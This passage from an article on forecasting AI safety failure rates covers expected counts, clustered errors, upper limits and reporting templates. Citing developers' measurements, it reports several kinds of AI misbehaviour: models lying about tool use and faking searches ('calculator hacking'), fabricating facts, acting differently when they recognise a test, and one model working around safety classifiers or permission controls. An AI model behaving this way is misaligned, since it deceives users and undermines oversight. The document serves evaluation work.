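1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of test prompts have a failure rate above 0.1, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts has one that high is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. This holds if the new prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test prompts.

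The random split described earlier tested the forecast on new wordings rather than new requests, because nearly every request had rewrites in both the evaluation and deployment sets. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the experiment hardly tested extrapolation to a larger scale.

New requests could give a much worse result. Suppose that three of the 309 requests are dangerous in every wording. A random split of the rewrites will almost always put examples of all three in the evaluation set. If the researchers instead assigned whole requests to one set or the other, with 30% going to evaluation, there would be a 34% chance that the evaluation set contained none of the three, which would make the forecast far too low.

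### Predicted and observed rates in production

The most direct way to check a deployment forecast is to compare it with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models. To make the forecast, they took real conversations that users had with the previous model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. An automated judge counted failures of 20 kinds. Because the prompts were a random sample of ordinary traffic, the failure rates needed no reweighting.

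For GPT-5.4, they used conversations with GPT-5.2 and compared the forecasts with rates in about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table shows eight of the 20 kinds, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error in the forecast |
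|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 times too high |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times too low |
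| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |

(Calculator hacking means using a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.)

Nine of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. These underestimates matter more for safety than the typical error, which was small. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts for several models.

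The forecasts were most useful when behavior changed. Among failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of failure that the challenging prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming each failure would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2.

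The effect of a forecast error on the probability of any failure depends on the size of the deployment. For calculator hacking, the forecast implies 0.17 failures in 10,000 replies, and the observed rate implies 3.5. If failures are independent, the probability of at least one is 16% at the forecast rate and 97% at the observed rate. In a million replies, the expected counts are 17 and 352, but both probabilities are practically 1, so checking only whether the forecast correctly predicted any failures would not reveal the 21-fold error.

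OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives forecasts for a later model, including 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. It reports that the median simulation error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These errors come from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, so they measure how realistic the simulation is, not how well it predicts a new model's behavior. OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with production rates because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

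Ordinary traffic also reveals little about very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen about 5,000 times in a billion messages. For such failures, developers need red-teaming sets, along with estimates of how common each kind of prompt is.

### When traffic changes or users adapt

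All these forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble past ones. Williams and colleagues measured how much this assumption mattered by using GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real system, and relatively little from the change in traffic. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging for successive versions of the same product, but a new tool or a new group of users could change the traffic much more.

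Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a harder test with older data. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with recent OpenAI models. The predicted rates were within a factor of about three of production rates on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. Few people used chatbots as agents in 2023 and 2024, so WildChat contains few examples of the situations in which these failures occur.

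Failure rates can also change while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of failure varied more during one deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest forecasting from the most recent traffic, although a longer period may capture seasonal changes better.

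A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, its measured failure rate will be too low even when the mix of prompts matches deployment.

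Users who adapt to the model are harder to allow for, because they look for prompts that make it fail and reuse them. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. Suppose a deployment receives 100,000 prompts a day, with an expected count of 2 failures. One user finds a prompt that makes the model fail half the time and posts it online, and the next day 1,000 people send it. The expected count rises to about 502, although the model hasn't changed. An evaluator could have measured the prompt's failure rate exactly and still not predicted this increase, because almost no one sent the prompt before it was posted.

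To catch such changes, a developer has to keep sampling traffic after release and recalculate the expected count as the shares shift. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure rate among recent prompts and using it to update their method's forecast.

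## Choose the number to report and state its limits

The same test log can support several true statements about a model, and they don't all help with the same decision. France's AI evaluation institute recommends first settling what decision an evaluation will inform and which results would change the next step, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

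### Match the number to the decision

When harms add up, the expected count is the number to report. If each failure takes a moderator an hour to handle, the average total is λ hours, however the failures cluster. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Someone staffing a review team would find it more useful to know that this means fewer than 100 cases per million completions.

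When a single failure is intolerable, the evaluator should report the probability of any failure. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about scores in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. They expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative results in most cases, because even one dangerous answer about chemical or biological weapons could do serious damage. In a pass-or-fail test, the maximum shows only whether the model failed at least once, so the corresponding forecast is the probability of any failure.

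When the aim is repair, the most useful number is how many distinct clusters failed, because thirty failures from one template may need only one fix. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, contrasts an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. Developers can target repairs for the first agent but not the second, yet both can have the same average failure rate.

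Suppose two models are each expected to fail ten times a year. The first model's failures occur independently, so its chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. The second has a 10% chance of developing a fault that causes 100 failures and otherwise never fails, so its chance of a year without any is 90%. Both models cost a company the same on average if it pays a fixed refund for each failure, but a company that would have to withdraw its product after the first failure should strongly prefer the second.

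### Whether to report only the expected count

Computing the expected count takes one multiplication, and the evaluator doesn't need to run any prompt twice or know how failures are related. Broadwater calls the calculation a "transparent mapping" from test results to deployment.

Expected counts also add. If three products built on one model have expected counts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 0.6, even if the same fault affects all three. If each product's failures are independent, their probabilities of any failure are 0.18, 0.26 and 0.10, but the sum of these is not the probability that at least one product fails. That probability is 0.45 if the products also fail independently of one another, and it could be as low as 0.26 if their failures coincide.

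The main argument against reporting the count alone is that readers will take it for a probability, especially when it is below 1. Even specialists make this mistake, as the footnote by Angell and colleagues about a million daily queries shows. The count also doesn't show whether failures tend to occur together. An expected count of 0.6 could mean a 45% chance of at least one failure or a 1% chance of 60 failures at once, and a company would prepare for these differently.

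The case against the expected count is stronger, but it supports reporting other numbers with the count rather than dropping it. An evaluator can add the number of failing clusters and an upper limit with almost no extra work, since both come from the same log. The evaluator can also report the probability of any failure and state its assumptions.

### One log from start to finish

An evaluator runs 2,000 requests ten times each. The model fails 7 times on one request, 4 times on another and once on a third, for a total of 12 failures. Assume that the requests are a random sample of the traffic to be forecast and share no template or author, and that the judge made no mistakes.

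The failure rate is 12/20,000 = 0.0006. At that rate, each request should have 0.006 failures. The squared differences from that figure add up to 65.9, so the clustered standard error is

√65.9/20,000 = 0.00041

The ordinary standard error is 0.00017. The clustered variance is therefore about 5.5 times the ordinary variance, and the effective sample size is about 3,600. A failing request fails in four of its ten runs on average, so c = 4.

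The evaluator now wants a forecast for 1,000 new requests, each run once. The expected count is

λ = 1,000 × 0.0006 = 0.6

and the probability of any failure is about 1 − e^(−0.6) = 0.45. The clump correction doesn't apply here, because a request that runs only once can't fail four times. Dividing λ by 4 would wrongly give 0.14.

Other forecasts from the same log give quite different numbers:

| What happens next | Expected count | Probability of any failure |
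|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new requests, one run each | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 new requests, ten runs each | 6 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 new requests, one run each | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| The same 2,000 requests, one more run each | 1.2 | 0.84 |

The 0.78 in the second row comes from an expected 6/4 = 1.5 failing requests. The last row uses the observed rates of the three requests, so the probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9.

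All these estimates are based on only three failing requests. The safest way to calculate an upper limit is to count requests rather than runs. Three of 2,000 requests failed at least once, and the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on that share is about 0.0039. The failure rate per run can't be higher than the share of requests that fail at least once in ten runs, so the same limit applies to it. The expected count for 1,000 new requests could therefore be as high as 3.9, which would make the probability of any failure 98%.

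This limit is cautious because it allows for the possibility that every failing request fails every time. Using the effective sample size instead gives a limit of about 1.8 on the expected count. Both limits are above 1, so the Markov bound does not constrain the probability. The evaluator can report 0.6 as an estimate of the expected count, but the data do not support it as an upper bound on the probability. Someone who ignored the repeats would get a limit of 0.97 and might wrongly believe that the test had ruled out an expected count of 1.

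For repair, the developer can examine the three failed requests in the log. The ten runs may have missed others, because a request that fails one time in 20 has a 60% chance of passing all ten. After the developer fixes the three, a rerun of the same set could show no failures even if the failure rate on new requests has barely changed.

### A reporting template

Eight entries are enough for a reader to check the forecast. The right-hand column fills them in for this log:

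| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of failure | One output that the judge labels harmful |
| Runs | 20,000, ten per request |
| Distinct prompts | 2,000 |
| Clusters | Each request is one cluster; no known links between requests |
| Failures | 12, in three clusters (7, 4 and 1) |
| Interval | Failure rate 0.06%; one-sided 95% upper limit 0.39%, calculated per request |
| Target traffic | 1,000 new requests from the same source, one run each |
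| Bound or estimate | Estimates: 0.6 expected failures, 45% chance of any. Upper limit on the expected count: 3.9 |

The unit matters most when testers work interactively. Anthropic says that Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 and got no working end-to-end exploit from that model alone. Those requests were steps in a much smaller number of attempts, so applying the rule of three to all 6,500 would greatly overstate the result's precision.

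The report should also identify the model version, its safeguards and the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the failure rate from about 5.4% to 7.6%.

Here is a badly worded summary of the log:

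> In 20,000 tests the model failed 12 times, so the probability of at least one failure in the next 1,000 requests is at most 0.6.

It counts repeats as separate tests, calls an expected count a probability and presents an estimate as an upper bound. A sound version is longer:

> We ran 2,000 requests ten times each, and the model failed 12 times, all on the same three requests. If we run 1,000 new requests of the same kind once each, we expect about 0.6 failures, with a 45% chance of at least one if requests fail independently. At 95% confidence, the expected number could be as high as 3.9, which would make at least one failure almost certain.

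### What official guidance asks for

Official bodies agree that evaluators should report uncertainty, but most of their guidance concerns capability tests. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for comment, and introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Smith's summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and avoid generalizing beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure.

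According to the Princeton comment, NIST recognizes in its draft that results vary with the random sampling of a model's outputs and with the choice of test items. NIST also suggests considering results for individual items as well as totals. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, along with reports of how much each task's results vary and how bad the worst outcomes are.

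However, repeating requests makes the estimate less precise for the same number of runs. If the evaluator in the example had used the same 20,000 runs on 20,000 different requests and found 12 failures, the upper limit on the expected count for 1,000 new requests would have been 0.97 instead of 3.9. Running every request once and repeating a random sample of them would give most of this precision and still show how failures cluster.

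NIST's *New Report* (on NIST AI 800-3, from February 2026) distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, while *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval. In the worked log, the standard error of the failure rate is about 0.00012 for the same 2,000 requests and 0.00041 for new ones. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

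A report can easily leave unclear what its interval covers, as the example wording in STREAM does. STREAM calls for the number of unique items, the number of runs, and an interval with its confidence level. Its sample text gives a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs of the full benchmark, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. That interval matches one calculated from the spread between the ten runs, which share the same questions, so it covers a rerun of the benchmark but not a new set of questions. The "target traffic" entry in the template is meant to prevent this confusion.

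The UK institute coordinates a ten-member international network that works on evaluation methods. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the members' points of agreement. It calls uncertainty estimates "critical for statistical validity" and asks evaluators to make headline findings understandable to non-specialists. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's first guidance document, advises evaluators to choose numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against cost. But it excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover how to turn a red-teaming log into a forecast.

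*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian AI Safety Institute paper published by the country's industry department (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For example, if a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. The paper also recommends that evaluators state whether a result describes a single attempt or a user who tries hundreds of versions of the same question. The institute advises withholding prompts and methods that could help an attacker. An evaluator can fill in all eight entries of the template without revealing those prompts or methods.

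### How one developer reports its results

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, gives a margin for most of its safety results. Without a system prompt, 94.67% (± 0.73%) of Fable 5.1's responses to harmful requests were harmless, compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Claude Opus 5. Neither the table nor its caption specifies whether the margin is a standard error or a 95% interval. The difference between the models is more than twice their combined margin, so the comparison is reasonably sound in either case.

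A reader can also use the margin of error to estimate the number of prompts. If ± 0.73% is a 95% margin for independent prompts, the test had about 3,600 of them. The reader can then compare that figure with the number of distinct prompts to see whether the calculation allowed for repeats and related wordings.

In the child-safety results, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses is 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends to an impossible 100.05%. Symmetric margins often extend past the possible values when a rate is near 0% or 100%, but exact intervals do not. The same table lists Opus 5's rate as 100% with no margin. If the test had 1,000 independent prompts, then by the rule of three that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, three times the rate observed for Fable 5.1.

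Clustering also affects the upper limit on the failure rate. Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios, each used to generate ten conversations. With no failures in the 160 conversations, the 95% upper limit would be 1.9% if the conversations were independent, but 17% if all ten from a scenario always had the same outcome.

In a separate test with an automated attacker, Anthropic standardized on eight runs per model "for tighter error bars and reproducibility". The extra runs make the result more precise for the tasks in the test, but they can't reduce the uncertainty about other tasks.

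### Signs of a mistake

A reviewer can find several common errors without access to the model:

- A "probability" above 1 is an expected count with the wrong label. The same mistake is harder to see below 1, so the reviewer should divide the figure by the number of planned runs. If the answer is exactly the failure rate, as with 0.6/1,000 = 0.0006, the figure is an expected count.
- An interval that ignores repeats will match the one calculated from the total number of runs. For the worked log, that calculation gives an upper limit of 0.097% instead of 0.39%. The gap can be much larger when a test has few prompts. Broadwater's failure rates come from 9,000 outputs per model but only 90 prompts, so the effective sample size could be anywhere between those numbers.
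- Zero failures reported as a zero rate means that the upper limit is missing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* handles this correctly. Where a model never failed on a template, it gives an exact interval from 0 to 5.3 in a million. If a report gives only the number of clean runs, the reviewer can apply the rule of three to the independent ones.
- A joint probability that equals the product of the separate rates probably assumes independence. In the worked log, multiplying 0.0006 by itself gives a chance of 0.00000036 that two runs of the same request both fail. The log contains 90,000 pairs of runs on the same request, and both runs failed in 27 of them. The observed rate is therefore 0.0003, more than 800 times higher.
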